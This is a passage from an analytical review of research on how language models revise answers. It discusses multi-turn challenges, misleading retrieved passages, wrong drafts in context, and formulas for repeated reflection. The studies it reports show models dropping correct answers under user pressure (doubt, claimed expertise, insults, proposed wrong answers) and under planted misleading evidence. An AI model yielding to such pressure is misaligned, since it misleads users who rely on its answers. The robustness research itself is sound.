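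### Eight kinds of challenge over eight rounds

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, extended the conversation to eight rounds and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They challenged only answers that were right at first, so their results show how well a model keeps right answers but not how often a challenge leads it to correct a wrong one.

The user challenged the model's answer in eight ways: asking whether it was certain, simply disagreeing, proposing a wrong answer, appealing to emotion, insulting the model, claiming expertise, claiming that most people disagree, and pretending to agree while naming a different answer. When the user repeated one kind of challenge eight times, accuracy stayed fairly stable. When the conversation included all eight kinds in random order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max became much less accurate. A model that keeps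 a correct answer under one kind of challenge may therefore still change it under another.

Initial accuracy did not reliably predict how well a model would keep its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 85% on its first answers to an average of 63.1% over the later rounds, while GPT-4o's fell from 78% to 71.3%.

As a remedy, Li, Miao and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from its answer's token probabilities and added this score to the conversation. GPT-4o's average rose to 74.8%. But a score that only made the model less likely to change its answers would have produced the same gain, because they tracked only answers that were correct at first.

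### Reasoning models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether working through a problem in detail makes a model better at defending its answer. They gave nine reasoning models the same eight kinds of challenge in random order. The table shows six of the nine and GPT-4o, the only comparison model. The last column comes from their counts of conversations.

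| Model | First answers right | Right answers kept, average over rounds | Right answers changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported |

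The first column gives percentages of all questions, while the counts imply that the second gives percentages of only those the model had answered correctly. A higher score in the second column than in the first therefore doesn't show that a model recovered from errors, though the researchers interpret it that way for several models.

Eight of the nine models did significantly better than GPT-4o on a consistency score from *Firm or Fickle?*. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest initial accuracy. The score for one conversation is

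consistency = *s*₀ + *s*₁γ + *s*₂γ² + … + *s*₈γ⁸

where *s* is 1 if the answer in that round is right and 0 if it is wrong, and γ is a number below one half. Early rounds count for more than all the later ones combined. With γ = 0.4, a wrong answer in the first follow-up costs 0.4 points, while wrong answers in all seven later rounds cost only about 0.27 together. A model that gives way once and recovers immediately can therefore score lower than one that gives way a round later and never recovers. This emphasis on early rounds probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on the score even though it kept slightly fewer right answers on average.

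The advantages were small to moderate, ranging from 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. GPT-4o was the only older model in the comparison, so the advantages could come from other improvements since its release rather than from training in long reasoning. The large differences among the nine models still show that such training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its right answers.

Li, Krishnan and Padman sorted the failures into five types:

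| Failure type | When it applies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Change after a question about certainty or plain disagreement | 338 |
| Social conformity | Change after a claim of expertise, a claimed majority or false agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Change after an emotional appeal or an insult | 278 |
| Suggestion hijacking | Change after the user proposes a wrong answer | 155 |
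| Reasoning fatigue | Repeated switching, or giving way only in the last rounds | 239 |

Apart from reasoning fatigue, the failure types depend mainly on the kind of challenge, so they describe when a model changed its answer better than they explain why. The counts also overlap. Without reasoning fatigue, they add up to 1,108, the number of conversations in which a right answer changed. Self-doubt and social conformity therefore account for 61% of those conversations, rather than the 50% of failures the paper reports.

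Only one of the eight kinds of challenge can cause suggestion hijacking, so it looks rare. Its count per kind of challenge is 155, close to the 169 for self-doubt and above the 139 for emotional susceptibility and the 112 for social conformity. Li, Krishnan and Padman also found that proposing a wrong answer had the highest or second-highest success rate against every model. Claims of expertise were the least effective challenge for most models. In FlipFlop, claiming a PhD also had a small effect.

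The confidence scores that had helped GPT-4o did not help the reasoning models. A right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random scores worked better than the measured ones, so any benefit of the method does not seem to come from telling the model which answers are reliable.

### Misleading reference material after an answer

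A later message can also include text that looks like evidence. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), Manczak, Lin and colleagues introduced MedQA-Followup, a test based on four-option medical exam questions. They distinguish shallow robustness (resistance to misleading material that comes with the question) from deep robustness (resistance to misleading material that arrives after the model has answered). They also separate direct suggestions of a wrong option from passages that make a wrong option look more plausible without naming it as the answer.

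In the most damaging message, the user presented a passage as relevant information they had found, then asked the model to reconsider. This imitated retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the context. Another model wrote the passages, which were meant to be medically accurate but misleading, favouring a wrong option.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5% after such a passage. Guessing would average 25%, so the passages were directing the model to wrong options rather than just making it uncertain. GPT-4.1 lost 48.3% of its original accuracy. A project page by Manczak and colleagues reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93.9% to 25.5%, and to 8.7% after further messages. The page describes a filtered set of 1,050 questions, so the difference between 13.5% and 25.5% isn't clear evidence that the newer model was more resistant.

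Follow-ups that directly suggested a wrong option did less harm. The two GPT models lost only 3.5% of their accuracy, although Claude Sonnet 4 lost 46.7%. Neutral requests to recheck made little difference to most models, but Claude Sonnet 4 was again the exception. For the other models, then, most of the damage must have come from the content of the message rather than from the extra turn.

Misleading suggestions in the first turn lowered the models' accuracy by 5.5% on average, and added context in a later turn lowered it by 39.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of timing, because the early and late tests used different material. Longer misleading passages also lowered accuracy more for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, an open medical model.

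A model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. On a question about the share of people with hepatitis A who died in an outbreak, MedGemma 27B's written reasoning correctly gave 5 deaths in 125 cases, or 4%. The model then chose 25% because the user had said that an answer checker expected that option, although the user had added that the checker could be wrong. A recheck that repeated the calculation would not have helped, since the calculation was already right.

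Several misleading messages together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In 85% of the combinations, accuracy was higher than it would have been if every error that a message caused on its own had also occurred in the combined conversation. Some models partly recovered after a second message. None of the follow-up templates included a passage written to support the right answer, so the test can't show whether a model that resists misleading passages would also reject useful ones.

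Accuracy can fall in later turns without any challenge. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used real patients' follow-up questions and found that the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn across five models, including GPT-5. Each turn had a new question, and the later ones may have been harder, so the increase doesn't measure harmful revision. But it does mean that studies of challenges need a comparison conversation of the same length without challenges.

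### Leading and neutral requests

Researchers testing reflection can also bias the result through their wording. In *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) took four requests from earlier studies and rewrote each to put less emphasis on finding faults. They tested both versions with Llama-3 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, on which the model's accuracy was 64.4% before reflection.

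| Leading request | Accuracy | *h* | More neutral request | Accuracy | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 57.8% | 18.9% | "Verify that the response below is correct." | 63.5% | 7.6% |
| Say whether the response is wrong, and what is wrong | 47.4% | 40.4% | Say whether it is correct, and what is correct | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Review and critique the response | 55.6% | 23.4% | Review and appraise the response | 57.5% | 21.3% |
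| Examine the response to identify errors | 53.2% | 32.5% | Examine the response | 54.3% | 27.3% |

The more neutral version gave higher accuracy in every pair, but all eight requests lowered the model's accuracy. In the first pair, the accuracies imply that the neutral wording reduced the beneficial revision rate from about 16% to 11%, while it cut the harmful rate by more than half.

In a second experiment, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues tried more conservative wordings. Accuracy on the first answers was 64.1%. Asking the model to check whether its answer was wrong lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Asking it to verify whether the answer was correct raised it to 65.0%, and a balanced request to check whether the answer was "wrong or correct" raised it to 65.2%. On GSM8K, the request that mentioned only errors lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 64.3%, and the balanced one lowered it to 81.3%.

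The conservative requests avoided harm mostly by leaving answers alone, as the neutral request did in the temperature-zero experiments. After the balanced request on MMLU, the model failed to identify 91.7% of its wrong answers. The researchers conclude that models can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is slightly too strong, because the few changes the model made were fairly well chosen. The accuracies imply that it corrected about 5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 1.2% of its right ones. That is a ratio of more than 4, and 1.8 would have been enough to keep accuracy from falling. With the request to look for errors, the ratio was about 1.1. However, the balanced result depends on fewer than 30 changed answers out of 1,000.

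### What happens when the turns repeat

A user may ask for several rechecks in a row. If the harmful and beneficial revision rates stay the same each time, the identity for one reflection turn applies again and again. Let *a*ₜ be the accuracy after *t* turns. Then

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*ₜ)*b* = *b* + (1 − *h* − *b*)*a*ₜ

Accuracy stops changing at the break-even point, *ah* = (1 − *a*)*b*, which gives a long-run accuracy of

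*a*\* = *b*/(*b* + *h*)

Subtracting *a*\* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each turn multiplies the distance from this value by 1 − *h* − *b*, so

*a*ₜ = *a*\* + (1 − *h* − *b*)ᵗ(*a*₀ − *a*\*)

With *a*₀ = 0.80, *h* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15, the long-run accuracy is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, and each turn closes 20% of the remaining gap. Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79, 0.782 and 0.776 over the first three turns, and to about 0.755 after ten. A model with the same rates that started at 0.60 would rise towards 0.75. Individual answers keep changing after accuracy has settled. With 1,000 questions, each further turn would on average change 37.5 right answers to wrong ones and correct 37.5 wrong ones.

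If *h* + *b* is greater than 1, accuracy alternates above and below its long-run value. In the extreme case, a model that always switches its answer to yes/no questions has *h* = *b* = 1, and its accuracy alternates between *a*₀ and 1 − *a*₀ forever.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round of self-correction, and the resulting predicted curve closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same value, as the formula predicts. With oracle stopping (*h* = 0), the long-run accuracy is 100% for any positive *b*.

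The procedure in this 2025 study by Yang and colleagues was well suited to constant rates. Each round repeated the question without challenging the answer and included only the most recent answer, so the model had no record of how often it had already changed its answer.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, fitted the same equation to conversations with repeated challenges. They sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times after the first answer. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. In a control with 500 questions, they repeated each question nine times without a challenge, and accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. This control, which FlipFlop lacked, suggests that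 the wording of the challenge caused most of the loss.

Their model predicted tenth-turn accuracy on held-out questions to within 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash after "Think again". Its long-run predictions are less secure. With "Are you sure?", the formula predicts a long-run accuracy of 25.8% for Gemini, but the lowest value He and colleagues observed was 36.4%. If that came in the last turn, accuracy would take more than 60 turns to come within a point of the prediction. With "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano fell to 19.1%, below its predicted long-run value of 21.8%. If the rates are constant, accuracy can cross that value only if *h* + *b* exceeds 1, so either the model was switching most of its answers or the estimated rates were slightly wrong for those questions.

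The formula also explains how accuracy can rise under repeated challenges without the model recognizing any errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by roughly 2 points from about 10% over the repeated challenges. A model that switches at random among five options has *h* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, so its accuracy tends to 20%, the level of guessing, and can improve if it starts below that. He and colleagues also favour this explanation for the gain.

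The assumption of constant rates can fail even if the model treats each question the same way at every turn, because some answers are more likely to change than others. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and never changes them. It starts with 200 right answers on the other 400, and each challenge makes 40% of the right ones wrong and corrects 10% of the wrong ones. Overall, the first challenge changes 80 of 800 right answers to wrong and corrects 20 of 200 wrong ones, so *h* and *b* are both 0.10 and the formula predicts a long-run accuracy of 0.50. The actual value is 0.68, because the 600 known answers never change and the other 400 questions settle at 80 right answers. Rates measured in a single turn can therefore make repeated challenges look more damaging than they are.

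The rates also depend on what the user says and on what the conversation already contains. Li, Miao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable under repetition but fell sharply with varied challenges, so rates measured with one message can't predict the effect of a different one. The rate also varies between conversations. Claude 4.5 never changed its answer in 317 of the conversations that Li, Krishnan and Padman followed but switched between right and wrong at least three times in 94 others, so an average rate for that model describes neither group well.

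## The model's own wrong draft as misleading context

Every reflection turn puts the model's first answer into the context. If that answer is wrong, the model rechecks the question with a plausible but faulty solution in its context. The experiments in which a user challenged the answer can't show how much harm the old answer does on its own, because the user's doubt was in the context too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested wrong drafts without a user's challenge. They use the term "contextual drag" to mean that a wrong draft makes similar errors more likely in the next attempt.

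### Eleven models with a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPQA, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), CRUXEval-I (a test of reasoning about code) and a number puzzle. Three commercial models took only the mathematics sets because of the cost. The experiment had three steps:

1. The open-weight models answered every question in a clean context. The three best models on each task supplied the drafts.
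2. The researchers kept only the questions on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 21 of the 30 problems in HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.
3. Each tested model answered every remaining question 16 times in a clean context, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two.

The model was instructed to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error and declare the draft correct or incorrect. It then had to write a complete solution, and could reuse any sound ideas from the draft.

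On HMMT 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.40% both with and without one wrong draft in its context. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 58.63% to 20.54%. Most of the open-weight models lost between 10 and 20 points on the mathematics sets, and GPT-5 lost about 6 points on HMMT 2025. A second wrong draft lowered accuracy further for every model on MMLU-Redux, but had mixed effects on mathematics.

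Gemini 3 Pro failed only 2 of 336 attempts in the clean context, so the problems were too easy to reveal much about it. On AIME 2025, its score fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. But its published scores match Gemini 2.5 Pro's exactly in six of the twelve mathematics conditions, including all three on AIME 2025, so one model's row may contain a copying mistake.

Every supplied draft was wrong, so the accuracy with one draft is a beneficial revision rate, *b*. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B corrected about a fifth of the drafts, but it solved nearly three fifths of the same problems without a draft. If revising only meant generating the answer again, the two rates would be about the same.

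Extra attempts did not remove the problem. In the clean context, at least one of five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B was right on 86.0% of the HMMT 2025 problems. With a wrong draft in the context, the share fell to 53.0%. A few more samples could still produce the right answer despite the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC, but they often failed to do so after a wrong draft.

GPT-OSS-20B never received its own drafts in this test, because it was not among the three best open-weight models on any task. The results therefore apply as much to one model revising another's work as to a model revising its own. The test also used only questions that good models sometimes get wrong, so the average loss over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

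### How the structure of a draft carries over

A lower score doesn't show that the model repeated the draft's mistakes, since the draft could have just distracted it. To test for repetition, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

In an invented example with the numbers 6, 3, 4 and 2, a wrong draft proposes (6 − 3) × 4 + 2, which makes 14. As a tree, with each operation above the quantities it combines, the expression looks like this:

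```
          +
         / \
        ×   2
       / \
      −   4
     / \
    6   3
```

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Changing the + at the top to × gives (6 − 3) × 4 × 2 = 24, a right answer at distance 1 from the draft. Another right answer, 6 × 3 + 4 + 2, is at distance 2 because two operations have to change.

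Cheng and colleagues measured the distance between each wrong draft and the models' answers. On average, the answers were closer to the draft when the models had read it than when they answered in a clean context. This was still true when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, so the models weren't just following that instruction.

This is good evidence that models carry over a draft's structure, but a small distance from the draft isn't necessarily a fault. In the example, the correct answer nearest to the draft is a sensible repair. Still, much of the reuse seems to have been harmful, since one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on the puzzle from 78.30% to 41.61%.

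### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

A model might repeat a draft's errors only because it fails to notice them. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they stated several times in the request that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. Second, they looked at only the original attempts in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect.

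| HMMT 2025 | Clean context | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% |

Nemotron-32B recovered most of its loss with the label, but GPT-OSS-20B recovered little, and GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the label than without it. On GPQA, the label raised the scores of all six models, but none reached its score in the clean context.

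On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher with a labelled draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. As on MalAlgoQA, the label also makes a lucky guess more likely by ruling out one option. A fairer baseline would be a model told which option is wrong but not shown the draft. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test, so the labelled drafts probably did more harm there than the scores suggest.

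The last column is harder to interpret. It includes only attempts in which the model judged the draft wrong, and a model is more likely to do that on problems it can solve, which raises the scores. GPT-OSS-20B still lost more than 20 points, which is strong evidence that an error can mislead a model even after the model recognizes it. The other five models scored about as well as in the clean context, or better, so much of their loss on HMMT 2025 may have come from accepting wrong drafts as correct. On GPQA, four of the six models remained 9 to 20 points below their clean scores even after judging the draft wrong, so a failure to notice errors can't explain the whole loss there.

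### Refining the same answer repeatedly

Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B on its own output. The model first answered in a clean context, then received its latest answer as the draft for each new attempt. Across 16 such sequences, average accuracy declined gradually over the rounds, whereas a majority vote over independent answers became steadily more accurate.

The recurrence for repeated reflection turns shows why this could happen. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B gave a right answer 76.79% of the time when the supplied draft was right, so its harmful revision rate *h* was about 23.2%. With *b* at 20.5% and an initial accuracy of 58.6%, the predicted accuracy after one round is

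0.586 × 0.768 + 0.414 × 0.205 = 0.535

The long-run accuracy, *b*/(*b* + *h*), is about 0.47. This estimate is rough because the rates come from other models' drafts, and *b* would probably be lower on the problems that GPT-OSS-20B itself gets wrong.

By the same estimate, wrong drafts cause only part of the decline. The model changed nearly a quarter of its right drafts to wrong answers, which at this initial level lowers accuracy by about 13.6 points in one round. Correcting wrong drafts raises it by about 8.5 points.

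### Revising or filtering the draft

If the draft is the problem, one remedy is to change it before the model answers again. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first, revision, has two steps:

1. The model sees the question and the draft, and writes an improved solution that corrects any mistakes.
2. The model sees the question and the improved solution, but not the original draft, and answers.

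The second method, filtering, begins with a plan that the model makes before it sees the draft:

1. The model sees only the question and writes a general strategy, without calculations or a final answer.
2. It then sees the question, the strategy and the draft, and copies out only the draft's correct and useful steps that fit the strategy.
3. It answers from the question and those steps.

On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.97% in the clean context and 16.86% with a wrong draft. Revision raised the score to 33.33% and filtering raised it to 43.70%. The recovered shares are

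revision: (33.33 − 16.86) / (46.97 − 16.86) = 0.55

filtering: (43.70 − 16.86) / (46.97 − 16.86) = 0.89

These shares overstate how much both methods recover. The 16.86% baseline comes from a prompt that told the model to verify the draft, an instruction that the final step of each method leaves out. Cheng and colleagues therefore give a second baseline in a column headed "1F-V", which their appendix shows to mean one false draft without the instruction to verify. On GPQA, this baseline is 26.66%, which lowers the recovered shares to 0.33 for revision and 0.84 for filtering.

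| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | HMMT 2025 | CRUXEval-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean context | 46.97% | 58.63% | 61.34% |
| Wrong draft, told to verify | 16.86% | 20.54% | 42.39% |
| Wrong draft, not told to verify | 26.66% | 42.26% | 45.11% |
| Revised draft | 33.33% | 62.20% | 61.24% |
| Filtered draft | 43.70% | 45.83% | 49.73% |
| Recovered by revision, fairer baseline | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| Recovered by filtering, fairer baseline | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

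Filtering was much better on GPQA, and revision was much better on the other two tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain revision's weakness by noting that the model still reads the wrong draft while revising, so the draft can mislead the revision too. Filtering starts from a plan that the draft couldn't have influenced. This explanation fits the GPQA result but not the others. Revision also gives the model two more attempts at a full solution, which may matter more for problems that need long calculations.

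The second and third rows matter for reflection in general. On HMMT 2025, the wrong draft alone lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by about 16 points, and the instruction to verify the draft lowered it by another 22. Cheng and colleagues suggest that checking makes responses longer, which can lower performance. But the effect depends on the model. On GPQA, the same instruction raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy with a wrong draft from 39.44% to 49.43% and Qwen3-32B's from 22.68% to 34.19%.

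Deleting the draft is simpler than either method. Every draft in this experiment was wrong, so deleting it would give the clean score with a single call to the model. Revision takes two calls after the draft, and filtering takes three. The extra calls are worthwhile only when the method beats the clean score, as filtering did for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025 (91.96% against 80.36%), or when the draft may well be right and the model would lose something by ignoring it.

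### Training a model to start again

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft after finding an error in it. They built 80,000 training examples, half with right drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the example joined the model's own check, which correctly rejected the draft, to a successful solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. For a right draft, the example joined a check that correctly accepted the draft to a short passage that reused its answer.

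Training raised accuracy on all four mathematics sets when the draft was wrong, but lowered it by more than 22 points on each set when the draft was right. From these two changes, we can calculate the share of drafts that would have to be wrong before the gain outweighed the loss, which is given in the last column of the table.

| | Wrong draft, before and after training | Right draft, before and after training | Break-even share of wrong drafts |
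|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 0.49 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 0.93 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 0.81 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 0.81 |

In the clean context, GPT-OSS-20B got between 41% and 60% of these problems wrong, depending on the set. On every set, that is below the break-even share, though only slightly on AIME 2024. So if drafts were wrong as often as the model's first answers, training would make its revisions less accurate overall.

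The drop in accuracy with correct drafts is surprising, because half of the training examples taught the model to reuse them. On HMMT 2025, the trained model scored lower with a correct draft than the original model did with no draft. It may have learned to reject drafts too readily, or the training may have made it worse at mathematics overall. Measuring the trained model's accuracy in a clean context would help to tell which.

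Another kind of training, which rewarded only a correct final answer, raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points when the context included a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this reward doesn't teach the model to start again after it finds an error.

### Old reasoning about a new image

With vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, researchers can check whether a model has actually looked at the evidence again. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of similar images with the same question but different answers. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then swapped in the other and asked the model to re-examine the image, leaving the earlier reasoning in the context. They used only pairs for which the model could answer both versions correctly without earlier reasoning.

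Five Qwen models gave the right answer for the new image in 35.28% of cases. In 39.22% of cases, they repeated the answer for the old image, although they could have answered correctly from the new one.

Fan and colleagues tested 16 models to find out which part of the earlier reasoning was responsible, removing different parts of it. Removing the observations, numbers and deductions raised the share of right answers by 43.76 percentage points more than removing the same amount of other text. Removing only the stated final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. So hiding a draft's conclusion is unlikely to keep a model from being misled if it can still read the steps behind that conclusion.

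The old reasoning could also still influence a model after it had given the right answer. Fan and colleagues took correct responses to the new image, deleted the sentences that supported the answer and let the model continue. It then gave the old answer in 69.01% of cases, compared with 7.17% when it had never seen the earlier reasoning. This was an artificial stress test, and the models seldom went back to the old answer when the researchers left the supporting sentences in place and asked the question again.

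Another of their tests is closer to an ordinary reflection turn because it used the models' natural errors and did not swap the image. Four Qwen models corrected 20.8% to 42.3% of their errors when their wrong reasoning stayed in the context, and 46.1% to 61.4% without it. Keeping the reasoning lowered each model's correction rate by 18 to 26 points.

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues added a new message that repeated the question, and kept the model from drawing on its old reasoning when it processed that message and wrote the new answer. They did this by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens to compute later ones. Across the five Qwen models, right answers rose from 35.28% to 53.61%, and repeats of the old answer fell from 39.22% to 3.67%. Adding the message without the block gave no reliable gain.

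Blocking the old reasoning removed the old answer much more often than it restored the right one. More than 40% of the new answers matched neither image. The models had answered all of these questions correctly from the image alone, so the recovered share is only about 0.28, or somewhat more if repeated clean runs would also have included some errors. Asking the question in a new conversation might work better, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

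### Whose error the model thinks it is correcting

A model might also treat an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either at the start of the model's own unfinished answer, for the model to continue, or in the user's message. When the question was 1 + 1 and the error was "The answer is 3", one model stopped right after the error in its own answer. When the error was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2.

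Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without built-in reasoning. This figure is the relative drop in success, not the share of their own errors that the models missed. With a blind spot of this size, a model that reached the right answer 60% of the time after an error in the user's message would do so 21.3% of the time after the same error in its own answer. Tsui planted most of the errors so that a model's success with an error in the user's message would show that it knew enough to correct the same error in its own answer.

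The result for natural errors is much weaker. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to correct, since the test can't show why they missed the rest. But the result suggests that presenting a model's draft as someone else's would fix few real mistakes.

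The comparison also differs from a reflection turn, where the error is in the model's earlier message but the model responds in a new turn. In Tsui's design, as he acknowledges, changing the apparent author of the error also changes whether the model responds in a new turn. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the difficulty of reversing course mid-answer. Reasoning models, which often do reverse course, had a small or negative blind spot.

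Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the fine-tuning data for ordinary models, which seldom contains an error followed by a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

The benchmark tests "Wait" only after errors, so its gains reflect only beneficial revisions. Adding "Wait" after a right answer might cause harmful revisions, as asking the model to "find problems" does. A fair test would also add "Wait" after right answers and report *h*.

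Cheng and colleagues put the drafts in the user's message and did not describe them as the model's own work, but the drafts still lowered accuracy sharply. Attributing an error to someone else may help an ordinary model notice a simple mistake, but it didn't protect reasoning models from plausible wrong solutions to hard problems.

### Repeating the same kind of failure

A model can also repeat a mistake on its second attempt because it tends to make that mistake whatever the context contains. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied repeated failures on a more open task, in which eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on this test has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but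 it costs 5.

Each tested model wrote four questions at a time, and three language models judged whether each question was valid, clear and not a copy of an existing one. The tested model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried to write replacements. The average share of acceptable questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

That rise is weak evidence for reflection. As with oracle stopping, the score could not fall, because the models replaced only the rejected questions. Retrying without written advice also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

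Weatherhead and colleagues found that, of the 567 retries that failed, 85.36% broke the same rule as the original question. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match in 74.69% of cases, so the observed rate is about 11 percentage points above chance.

The advice probably did not cause the models to repeat their failures, because the share was slightly higher (88.8%) for plain retries without it. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads after reasoning that it was not part of the test, although it was. It submitted the riddle again on the next attempt, with the same justification. The same false assumption may have led to both submissions. An experiment would need to compare retries with fresh attempts that had no failed questions in the context to show that the failed questions themselves caused the repetition.

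## Reasoning models that recheck within a single answer

A reasoning model already does some rechecking within a single answer, so a reflection turn helps only if it improves on that answer. How much it can add depends on how well the model's own rechecking works, with and without interference in the context.

### After the first candidate answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these checks change an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model read each chain of thought and marked every line that stated a candidate final answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked candidates. A program then compared each candidate with the known solution.

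More than 90% of the checks that followed a candidate answer left it unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, but their final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first.

The 2% is a share of all checks, and a model may confirm the same right answer several times, so it is not a beneficial revision rate. If a model's first candidates are right 70% of the time and its final answers are right 73% of the time, its checks have removed a net tenth of its errors. This gain is modest, but separate reflection turns in clean contexts often lowered accuracy.

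Kang and colleagues also tried stopping a model once it had produced a few plausible candidate answers. This cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. The checks had added only 1.4 to 3.5 points, so stopping early may lose much of that gain.

The study counts only checks that follow a complete answer. If a model corrects an error before reaching its first answer, the study treats that correction as part of the first attempt. On the hardest problems, the first answer came later and fewer checks followed it, so much of the useful checking may happen before any answer appears.

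A training experiment supports the paper's emphasis on the first attempt. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on chains of thought that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longer chains were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later checks for 0.3. Training on examples full of rechecking seems to have improved the models' problem solving but had little effect on their ability to correct a finished answer.

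### Disturbing a chain of thought

All of these errors arose naturally in clean contexts. To test recovery from interference, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning while it was under way. Their main test used nine open-weight reasoning models and 600 mathematics problems that all the models had solved. It had four steps:

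1. The researchers took a model's own successful chain of thought and cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
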